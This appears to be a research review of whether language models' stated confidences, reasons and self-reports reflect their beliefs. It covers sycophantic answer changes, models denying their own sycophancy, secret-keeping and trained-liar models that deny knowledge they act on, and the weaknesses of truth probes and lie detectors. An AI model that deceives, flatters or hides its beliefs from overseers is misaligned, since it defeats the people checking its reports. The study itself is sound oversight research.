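The experiment covered four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. For 200 cases in each, a model gave a probability of the condition and, separately, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The models were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Taking the choice into account reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

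The models did better on the second test, which was whether their choices shift in the right direction as the probability they report rises. Choices clearly shifted that way in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever.

Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that fails the first test as knowing more than it says. The agent may lack access to part of what it knows, or it may be holding something back. Random variation could also explain the failure. If a model's view of a patient varies a little between conversations, its stated probability and its choice are two noisy readings of the same evidence, and two readings predict better than one. An overseer could check this by asking for the probability many times and averaging the answers. If the choice still adds information beyond that average, random variation is not the reason.

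The researchers also told the models that they would be scored on squared error, as under the Brier rule. The figures from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did when the same question was repeated. Llama 4 Scout's changed much more, so at least one of its two sets of figures was a poor measure of any fixed credence.

More recent models do better on a related measure. Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from sixteen answers about each case, and checked how much of that estimate's predictive value a single stated probability could provide. For the best models, the stated probability achieved over 90% of the estimate's improvement over guessing. An engineer with such a system can ask one question instead of sixteen, at least when the decision depends on a single yes-or-no unknown.

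Stakes are another source of mismatch. If a needless call-out costs 1 and a missed valve fault costs 10, the engineer should send a technician whenever the probability of a fault is at least 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The costs determine this threshold, but they shouldn't change the probability, because they aren't evidence about the valve. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether costs change the probabilities that models give. They took 200 cases from 20 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure, and asked each model five times for a probability based on the evidence alone. Then, in a fresh conversation, they added the costs and asked for a probability and an action together.

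The six models tested, none with more than 12 billion parameters, failed in two ways. Their stated probabilities shifted when the costs appeared, and they often chose actions that did not fit the probabilities they had stated. The first failure might be a real change of belief, if the model has no settled view and forms a new one from each prompt. The model might also have a policy of reporting whatever number justifies an action, as a worried operator may say "it's almost certainly the valve" to get a technician out of bed.

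The researchers then trained the models to stick to the probabilities they had given earlier and take the actions those implied. This made the models much more coherent, often on new subjects and wordings too. But after this training, coherence is weaker evidence of honesty, because a model has learned to act on its original number even if that number did not express what it believed. A dispositionalist might reply that the number has become the model's belief, since the rest of its behavior now matches it.

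Some methods assume that a model's reports match its beliefs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) uses a model's stated probability as a stand-in for its belief, then infers from the model's choices which errors it treats as worse. If the stated probability does not match the model's belief, the inferred preference will be wrong too.

### Calibration

A system's stated confidence is calibrated if events to which it gives 70% happen 70% of the time. Calibration compares reports with the world, so it is useful to an engineer who treats the system as an instrument. It is much weaker evidence about whether the reports express beliefs. If valves cause seven in ten alarms, a system that always gives a 70% probability that a valve caused the alarm is perfectly calibrated, even though it may have noticed in a particular case that the valve is fine.

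In the table of 100 alarms, the system's reports were calibrated too, yet its orders showed that it could tell some of the cases apart. Yamin and colleagues found the same thing in practice when they recalibrated the models' probabilities to match how often patients were actually ill, and the models still failed the first test. Recalibration only relabels the numbers a model has given, so it can change 90% to 70% where 70% would be right, but it can't recover a distinction missing from the reports.

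Stated confidence also responds to irrelevant evidence, which a Bayesian agent would ignore. According to *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), language models were confident and accurate when given true evidence on the question, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence and became less confident and less accurate when given irrelevant evidence. An engineer who pastes in the whole night's readings may therefore get a lower stated confidence than one who pastes in only the three that matter.

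The order of questions also matters. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the two models tested gave different probabilities when researchers first asked them how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. People who answered the same questions showed no such effect. So calibration measured with one set of questions may not hold for another. A company that tests its system with a question asked on its own should not assume the result holds in a long conversation.

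### Forecasts of a change of mind

The Ramsey test suggests an experiment. The engineer asks, "If you learned that the sensor was sound, how confident would you be that the valve is faulty?" She then opens a fresh conversation with the same readings, adds that the sensor has tested sound, and asks about the valve.

She should also work out the credence that conditionalization requires. If the system's present credences are 0.7 for the valve, 0.2 for the sensor and 0.1 for the pump, the required credence is 0.875. A system that forecasts 0.875 but moves to 0.95 when it gets the news can calculate the conditional probability but can't predict its own response. A system that forecasts 0.95 and moves to 0.95 breaks the Bayesian rule but correctly predicts its response. The second system is less rational, but its conditional reports are more useful to her.

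No published experiment seems to have run exactly this test, though several come close. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make predictions about income, house prices and heart disease, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000 a year. They then asked each model to change the details so that it would have given the opposite answer, and checked its answer to the altered case in a new conversation. Each task had at most 1,936 possible cases, so they could ask the model about every one and find exactly where its answer changed.

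| | When asked for any change that would flip the answer | When asked for the smallest such change |
|---|---|---|
| Altered case did flip the answer (income task) | 97% | 36% |
| Altered case was the nearest one that would (all tasks) | 3% | 15% |

The high figure in the first column is less impressive than it looks. When asked how a house would have to differ for the model to price it above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases OpenAI's o3 described the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That answer is correct, but it doesn't show whether a much smaller change would be enough. When models tried to identify such a change, they were usually wrong.

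Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B to test whether the models lacked a consistent point at which they changed their answers. Its answers were stable except close to the boundary, and 91.4% of the failed forecasts failed under all 50 wordings. The models could also calculate how far apart two cases were. The forecasts therefore most likely failed because the models have poor access to their own tendencies. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but more capable ones did no better, and reasoning before answering did not seem to help.

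The experiment differs from the engineer's in that the model picks the new information itself, and that information replaces part of the old description, whereas ordinary news would add to it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) instead takes information away. Researchers asked models that accept both pictures and text what they would answer without the picture or without the text, and then withheld that input. With two models and four rewordings of the question, actual answers changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons and less often in 4.

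The predictions also depended on how the question was worded. One version mentioned that a model would be expected to repeat its answer if the missing input added nothing. When the researchers removed that hint, the median predicted rate of change on one dataset rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Given such a large increase, the predictions probably depended more on the wording than on anything the models could detect about themselves.

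Asking a system whether it accepts an "if" sentence can give a misleading picture of what it would believe. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) gives the example "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working." The TV will very probably work if Mark is wearing socks, but the sentence sounds wrong because the socks have nothing to do with the TV. The language models in that study were sensitive both to the conditional probability and to whether the two halves were related. So a system might reject "if the sensor is sound, the clock is right", learn that the sensor is sound, and still believe that the clock is right. It would fail a crude Ramsey test without having misjudged itself. The engineer can avoid this by asking what the system would believe after learning that the sensor is sound.

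### Actual changes of mind

Other experiments test only whether models revise their conclusions, without first asking them to predict whether they would. *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early set of questions for this, called Belief-R. In one example, a model reads that if a student has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late in the library. If the third sentence it reads is "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", that casts doubt on the conclusion, because the library may close. The conclusion is unaffected if the third sentence is instead "If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library", which only adds another reason to study.

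About 30 models generally struggled to revise their conclusions when they should have. Those that were better at giving up a conclusion also tended to give up conclusions they should have kept. These results may reflect how the models read as much as what they believe, because the right answer depends on recognizing, for example, that a sentence about opening hours states a requirement, and the researchers settled such cases by majority vote among human annotators.

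Yamin and colleagues checked whether a model's present credence equals the average of its credences after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely that news is, as a coherent agent's does. In the plant example, the sensor has a 0.8 chance of passing its test, so the average is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7. In the medical tasks, the models usually missed this equality by much more than a simple statistical predictor did. Models whose choices fitted their reports well did not necessarily do well on this check.

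*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities models give in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that equivalent claims should get equal probabilities, but that stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue. One reason may be that a model can read its earlier answers in the dialogue and make the next one fit them. An engineer who asks for two credences in the same dialogue and divides one by the other will then get a coherent ratio, but it may not predict how the system responds when it later receives new information.

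A credence does not show how firmly an agent holds it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Same Answer, Different Future* with a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who initially considers every bias equally likely, and has seen k heads in n tosses, assigns heads on the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). An observer who has seen one head in two tosses therefore assigns it 1/2, and so does an observer who has seen twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is heads, the first observer moves to 3/5 and the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

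One experiment gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a full record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of how many were heads and how many tails. It then added the same new tosses in both cases and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to the model. For an ideal observer, the old evidence is worth 64 new tosses whether it comes as a record or a summary.

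| Form of the evidence | What 64 old tosses were worth, in new tosses |
|---|---|
| Full record | 20 to 53 |
| Summary of the counts | 9 to 151 |
| Either, if the model first wrote out the counts while reasoning | 58 to 67 |

In the first two rows, the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers told a model the coin's probability of heads, no amount of new evidence changed its answer to one question. When they used another question with the same correct answer, the model gave the stated probability as much weight as 54 tosses.

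Li and colleagues conclude that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out how firmly to hold it each time from the text they reread. If so, some reports of how a model would respond to new evidence have no settled disposition to match. Suppose one copy of the plant's system has last year's alarm log in its memory and another has a one-line summary of it. Both may give a 70% probability that the valve is at fault, then give different probabilities after the next reading. An engineer who replaces a long log with a summary should test the system on new readings, because checking that it still gives 70% would not reveal the difference.

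### Answers that change under challenge

When the engineer asks, "Are you sure?", the system changes its diagnosis from the valve to the sensor. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, discusses two sets of experiments with this pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers when a user disagreed, and Laban and colleagues found that even a bare request for reassurance reduced accuracy. Wu thinks these results make it unsafe to treat a first answer as a settled belief, but don't show that every change was irrational or that the models have no beliefs.

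To say when a change would reveal a fault, Wu uses a theory of belief by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. On this theory, an agent believes A if its credence in A stays above some threshold, at least one half, on every supposition compatible with all its beliefs. A belief in this sense should survive a challenge. If the challenge is compatible with everything the system believes and the system conditionalizes on it, its credence in A will still be above one half. Its credence in not-A will then be below one half, so it can't believe not-A. A flip from A to not-A is therefore impossible if all of these hold:

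- The first answer expressed a belief that meets Leitgeb's condition.
- The challenge was evidence to which the system had given some probability, and it was compatible with the system's whole belief set.
- The system revised by conditionalization.
- The later answer faithfully expresses a belief that also meets the condition.

When a system changes its answer after a challenge, its first answer may have been a guess, its last answer may be politeness, or the tester may have misjudged what the challenge meant to the system. The change alone does not show which of these happened.

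A challenge can itself be evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a system tells an engineer that a valve is faulty, and its credences are 0.7 in a valve fault, 0.2 in a sensor fault and 0.1 in a pump fault. Because the engineer knows the plant, the system expects her to question 20% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. If she questions this answer, the system should multiply each credence by the probability that she would do so if that fault were the real one. This gives 0.14, 0.16 and 0.08, or 0.37, 0.42 and 0.21 when scaled to sum to 1. The sensor is now the most probable fault, so an honest system should change its answer. On Leitgeb's theory, the system never quite believed that the valve was faulty, but its first answer was still its best guess.

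If a tester's script asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question carries no information about whether the answer is right, and the system should keep the valve as its answer. But the system may not know that a script is asking. The engineer could tell it, "I ask this after every answer, right or wrong." A system that was treating her question as evidence should then stop changing its answers, while one that gives way out of politeness may keep changing them.

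*BASIL* (2025) proposes a measure of overreaction. It applies Bayes' rule to a model's own stated probabilities and compares the result with the probability the model gives next. In the paper's example, a fall from 0.7 to 0.37 would be correct and a fall to 0.05 would be excessive. The method deliberately treats stated probabilities as the model's beliefs, so it can show that a series of reports is incoherent, but not whether the model's belief changed or only its answers did.

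How readily a model changes its answer after pushback can also have little to do with the question. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models trained on first-person reactions that express a negative belief about worth with models trained on the positive counterpart. A Llama 3.1 model changed its answer after pushback 19 to 23 percentage points more often with the negative training than with the positive. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the gap was only about one point. A developer who gives the plant's assistant a more diffident manner might therefore make it change its diagnoses more often without changing what it has learned about valves.

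Asking the system beforehand whether it will give way is unlikely to help. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read abstract descriptions of situations and reported how they would behave. On tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users, they almost always denied that they would be sycophantic. Across all the tests, the average correlation between direct self-reports and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation.

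A policy of avoiding embarrassing admissions explains part of this. When researchers asked about a generic subject instead of the model itself, most of the understatement disappeared and the correlation rose to 0.16. When they asked in which of two situations the behaviour was more likely, the correlation reached 0.22. Both figures are still low, so the models probably also had little information about their own behaviour. The information they did have seems to have been mostly about AI assistants in general.

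### Stated reasons

Systems also report the reasons for their choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared these stated reasons with reasons they inferred from the choices themselves. A model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and then named the attribute that mattered most. Other versions involved policies and software. The researchers used 400 problems of each kind to estimate how much weight each attribute had in the model's choices, and tested the estimates on 100 more.

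In their method, an attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options on that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level more effective and two levels safer than drug B, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety contributes 2. Safety is therefore the main reason for choosing A, even though efficacy has the greater weight.

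Across four families of models, the estimated weights predicted 80.4% of choices. The attribute the model named as its main reason matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. Asking the model in a fresh conversation to score each attribute's importance did about equally well, at 61.3%. The named reasons were far from random, since models almost never named an irrelevant attribute such as the symmetry of the packaging. Many mismatches also occurred when the top two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. The stated reason disagreed with the inferred one in 42% of the cases where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11% of those where they were furthest apart.

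The inferred reason could be wrong, because the estimated weights failed to predict a fifth of the choices. Freedman and Toni therefore took 314 cases in which the stated and inferred reasons differed, and removed one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the inferred reason changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the stated reason, so the model's behaviour was a better guide to its reasons than its own account.

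This is weak evidence of dishonesty, because nothing in the set-up gave the models a motive to hide that they cared about safety. It is more plausible that the models had limited access to their own priorities, or had no fixed priority to report. When the researchers changed the order of the attributes or asked again, two answers to the same problem named the same attribute only 62% of the time.

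Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an overseer may read it as a fuller statement of their reasons. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the reasoning versions of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B named the inferred reason more often than the versions without reasoning; GPT-5-mini, for example, improved from 62% to 77% on software. The reasoning version of Ministral-3-14B did worse on all three subjects, though it was also trained separately from the version without reasoning.

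Unlike a reason given afterwards, a chain of thought can help produce the answer. Li and colleagues found that when a model wrote down how many heads it had counted, its estimate followed the written count even when the count was wrong, so the count was one of the causes of the estimate. But a model that does not need the written step may reach its answer another way. The mid-sized models in the same study, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, tracked a record of tosses better than they could count the heads in it. If such a model wrote out a count to explain its estimate, it would be describing a method it had not used and could not have carried out reliably.

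If the plant's system writes "the pressure trace rules out the pump", the engineer can test the claim by running the system again without the trace. If it still rules out the pump, the trace was not needed. She should repeat the test several times, since the answer might have changed even with the trace included. The test also covers only the reasons the system mentioned. If the system favours the valve because a supervisor's name appears at the top of the log, she would think to remove the name only if she already suspected it mattered.

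## Checking reports against a model's internal states

A supervisor's name at the top of the log might sway the system's diagnosis without the system mentioning it or the engineer thinking to test for it. Anyone who runs a language model can record its activations, the numbers it computes for each word, so she could check those instead. If the activations indicate that the valve is faulty while the system answers "the pump", she has a reason to doubt that answer without relying on the system's other answers.

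### Training a probe on labelled statements

To read such numbers, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. They collect statements that people can label as true or false, feed each one to the language model, and record the activations at one layer on the last word, where the model has processed the whole statement. The simplest probe then computes

p = σ(θ · x + b),

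where x is the list of activations, θ a list of weights of the same length, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The probe never receives the words themselves.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, did this with multi-layer probes and 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They tested each probe on a topic they had left out of its training, so that it could not succeed by learning what true sentences about that topic look like. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. When they gave one of the models a few examples and asked it directly whether statements were true, its accuracy averaged 54%, barely better than guessing.

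A model could register a statement as false after writing it. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model writes one word at a time and can't take words back. Given the opening "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false, because few true endings were left. The falsehood could still affect later activations, since the model may need to correct it in the next sentence.

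### Searching for consistency without labels

A probe trained on labels needs people who know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, they gave the model one text that answered "Yes" and another that answered "No". A probe assigned these texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimized the average of

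(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared sum penalizes a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. That term alone would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything, so the other term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. A pair of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Neither term uses any information about what is true.

A probe could also get a low loss by detecting whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts.

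Across ten datasets and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompt corrupted the model's answers but left the internal signal intact, as an overseer would hope. But the wrong examples hardly lowered the other models' accuracy, so the evidence comes mainly from one system.

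The probe's output isn't a credence because, as Levinstein and Herrmann explain, a probe that outputs 0.7 and 0.3 can always lower its loss by moving towards 1 and 0, however unsure the language model is. At best, the method could show the engineer which fault the system accepts, but not that the system is only 70% confident in that diagnosis. A probe trained on labels can be accurate without expressing the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. By reversing the uncle's advice, the forecaster can make excellent forecasts that depend entirely on the uncle's views but don't express them.

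### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods for LLaMA 30b, a larger model. They then negated statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example, and checked whether the probes' classifications changed. About half the negated sentences were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The ranges below cover three layers of the model.

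| What the probe learned from | What it was tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other topics | Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Other topics | Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
| All topics, plus negated statements about companies | Negated scientific facts | 53–60% |
| Other topics | Statements about companies | 72–77% |
| Other topics | Negated statements about companies | 43–56% |
| All topics, plus negated scientific facts | Negated statements about companies | 57–63% |

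A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been right about the negated scientific facts less than 20% of the time, so these probes did respond to it, but not nearly enough. The results in the third and sixth rows are more worrying, because those probes were trained on the original sentences and hundreds of other negations and were still only a little better than guessing.

Consistency search did no better, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%. Its loss was close to zero, so the training had worked as intended. But at two of the three layers, the probes' average output was at least 0.97 for sentences without a negation and at most 0.04 for sentences with one. These probes had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the formula perfectly. Subtracting the averages should have removed that signal, but it didn't. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024),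 the method assumes that after the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the next most prominent one is knowledge, but it may be something else.

### What a probe may have found instead of truth

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training sentences would probably produce better probes. Their main objection would still apply, because a probe that works on statements people can label may be tracking common belief or ease of verification instead of truth. Requiring the probe's outputs to be coherent doesn't rule this out. Since probes are trained to predict labels, one that tracks common belief could even predict them better than one that tracks truth wherever the labels are wrong.

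In the plant, the danger is that a probe may detect whether a supervisor would mark a statement correct, rather than whether the model believes it. Suppose developers train a probe on old alarms, using the causes in the maintenance log as labels. If the probe has learned to detect what supervisors would write, it will agree with an evaluation simulator whenever the supervisor is wrong, and the engineer will take this agreement as confirmation of the model's report. The impossibility theorem for behavioural training does not rule out feedback based on internal states, but a probe trained on the same flawed verdicts can reintroduce the flaw.

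She can rule out particular alternatives by testing the probe on cases where those alternatives differ from the truth. For example, she could use alarms where a later inspection showed that the log was wrong. If the probe's output matches the inspection, the probe isn't just tracking the log. But each such test excludes only an alternative that someone has thought of.

Recent work suggests the worry is realistic. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating a character's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Many strongly tracked whether the model was following its instructions or how likely its response was, both of which had gone together with truth in the probes' training data. If the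 plant's operators had instructed the system to defer to supervisors, a probe that tracked obedience could mark "the pump" as honest because the system was obeying.

### Putting questions to activations

A probe detects only the property it was built to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Researchers run the original model on some text and record its activations. They then give the oracle a prompt containing a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and add the recorded activations to the oracle's own at placeholder positions in the prompt. The training set had about a million examples, which included questions about instructions the original model had received, yes-or-no questions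 about a text, and questions about the words that came before or after it.

They then tried the oracles on models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One gives hints about a secret word but never says it, another acts on knowledge of the user's gender but denies having it, and a third follows instructions hidden in code. The oracles recovered the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals, and did better on the hidden instructions by 59% to 52%. On one of the three tasks, a method that used only the models' text beat the oracles. These secrets are also simple. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), which introduced the secret-word models, notes that none of the methods tested was close to perfect, even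 though the secret was a single word.

An oracle's answer is also a report, but it is useful to an overseer because the oracle has no obvious reason to share the original model's motives. One of its faults is what researchers call text inversion: the oracle may reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from that, as anyone who had read the prompt could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this makes oracles hard to evaluate. If the engineer's oracle says "the system believes the valve is faulty", it may only have recovered the pressure readings and inferred the fault itself.

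To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented people, such as a Maria Silva who likes pizza, and gave each model only a name. The oracle then had to name the person's favourite food, which it couldn't get from the prompt. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So they extract some information from the network beyond the prompt, though not much.

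Karvonen and colleagues also found that the oracles often guess wrong, and that they don't express uncertainty because they weren't trained to. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the activations may still contain it, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) stresses. The order of the options can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" with the options in both orders, in case it favoured the one it had read last.

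### Planting a false belief

Researchers could test these instruments better if they knew what a model believed, and one way to know is to train the belief into it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 documents that took a falsehood for granted, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages.

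The trained models used the false claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They mostly kept to it when told that they had just learned something false, and when another model argued against them for four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt also used it, but often gave it up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to adopt whatever facts a marked part of the prompt contained. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still gave up the beliefs when challenged over several turns.

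Slocum and colleagues then applied truth probes trained on unrelated general knowledge. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probes usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. This is encouraging because the planted claim is neither true nor commonly believed, so the probes were tracking something about the model rather than the world. But they may have been tracking how often the training text stated a claim, since the model had just been trained on 40,000 documents stating the planted one. The probes also classified claims from a prompt as true, although the models abandoned many of those under pressure. A probe may therefore classify a claim as true whether the model firmly believes it or is merely going along with it.

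In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to separate false claims from true ones. The probes picked out most of the planted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's original training. The researchers warn that a model may represent a planted claim differently and still believe it. For example, their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that.

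### Telling lies from errors

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes how Liars' Bench, a collection of model responses, separates lies from errors. A response counts as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. If the model always gets the question wrong, the response counts as an error.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared lie detectors on lies that models told because of a prompt and on lies they had learned in training. For the trained lies, they built 13 models with hidden behaviours. One treats every user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", the feminine form, and its written reasoning attributes this to the user's gender. When asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

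The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detectors' scores seem to have dropped for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead of training, the first and third detectors still did little better than guessing, so they had failed to generalize to that kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training had weakened its signal. Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies, but the researchers had kept only cases where the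 reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

When 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters were prompted to lie, all the detectors tended to do better on the more capable models. Nobody has shown that this holds for models trained to lie.

Published figures also need checking. Cooney and colleagues repeated a well-known 2025 experiment in which a probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. After they corrected an error in how the code set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2%. The likelihood ratio is still high, about 73, but it may not be enough where lies are rare. If the plant's system lied in one answer out of 1,000, then among 100,000 answers the probe would flag about 73 lies and 999 honest answers, so only about 7% of the flagged answers would be lies.

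Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful alongside other checks but can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. The best single-layer detector they built for GLM 5.1, a large open model, reached only 0.91 even on prompted lies.

### The circle in testing a probe

To test a probe, researchers need cases where they already know what the model believes, and they usually know this from what the model says or does. In Cooney and colleagues' prompted test, as in the MASK benchmark, the evidence is the model's answer to a neutral prompt, which is another report. In their trained models, the evidence is the written reasoning, which is also text the model produced. Passing these tests therefore shows that the probe and one kind of report agree about when another kind of report is false.

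Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the circularity. Showing that a model has a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies that some method can already detect. If a model concealed its belief in every answer and every line of reasoning, researchers would either leave that model out of the test or label it honest.

These tests can still provide evidence. Agreement between a model's answers and a probe is informative if the two tend to fail for different reasons. A neutral answer may be wrong because the model is being agreeable, and a probe may be wrong because it is responding to the word "not". If they agree over many cases, neither fault is likely to explain the agreement. But they would also agree if both followed what people would mark as correct, and they would then mislead an overseer who relied on either.

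Planting a belief gives researchers firmer evidence than a self-report alone, because they know what they put into the training documents whatever the model says afterwards. But they don't know what the model learned from those documents. In Cooney and colleagues' example, a model that developers have trained to say the sky is green may believe it, may believe the sky is blue and be lying, or may have learned a reflex without having any belief about the sky's color. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes a similar point about a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, which probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. It argues that working out what these models believe is ultimately the same problem as working out what ordinary models believe.

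This risk has appeared in practice. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of publicly available models with planted behaviours and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model that was meant to believe its users were women assumed they were men 23% of the time in new situations.

To address this, they looked for the belief in tasks unlike the training examples, such as the French translation, where the model has to use the belief without being asked about it. The newer of their two base models behaved as intended in 78% of such cases, and the older in 60%. These results are still behavioural evidence, but they are harder to explain as a reflex because the training examples did not cover these tasks. The approach also applies the criterion of use, one of the four proposed for belief-like states, before anyone tests a detector.

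A probe that passes tests on planted beliefs may still fail on beliefs from ordinary training. Planted beliefs may be easier to find, because narrow training leaves traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that researchers can reduce these traces by using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text, but that this also affects how far the model adopts the false claim. Planted beliefs may also be harder to find, because a model can learn them unevenly. Karvonen and colleagues' models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly but did little better than guessing when the same questions required a yes or no. When an oracle failed on those models, their uneven knowledge may have been the cause.

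Lies that researchers train into a model also differ from lies that arise naturally. Cooney and colleagues had a prompted model act out each hidden behaviour, then trained the model on edited transcripts without the prompt, so its lies probably still resemble prompted ones. A system that learned to deceive because deception earned rewards might represent its lies very differently. Cooney and colleagues also didn't train any model to evade the detectors, which is the case an overseer would most need to know about.

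Training on documents instils lasting beliefs in a network's weights, such as "pumps of this type never fail", but the plant engineer is asking about a judgement the system has formed from tonight's readings. She could test a probe on such judgements by replaying the readings from old alarms whose causes she knows. She would then know exactly what evidence the system had, but would still have to establish what it concluded.
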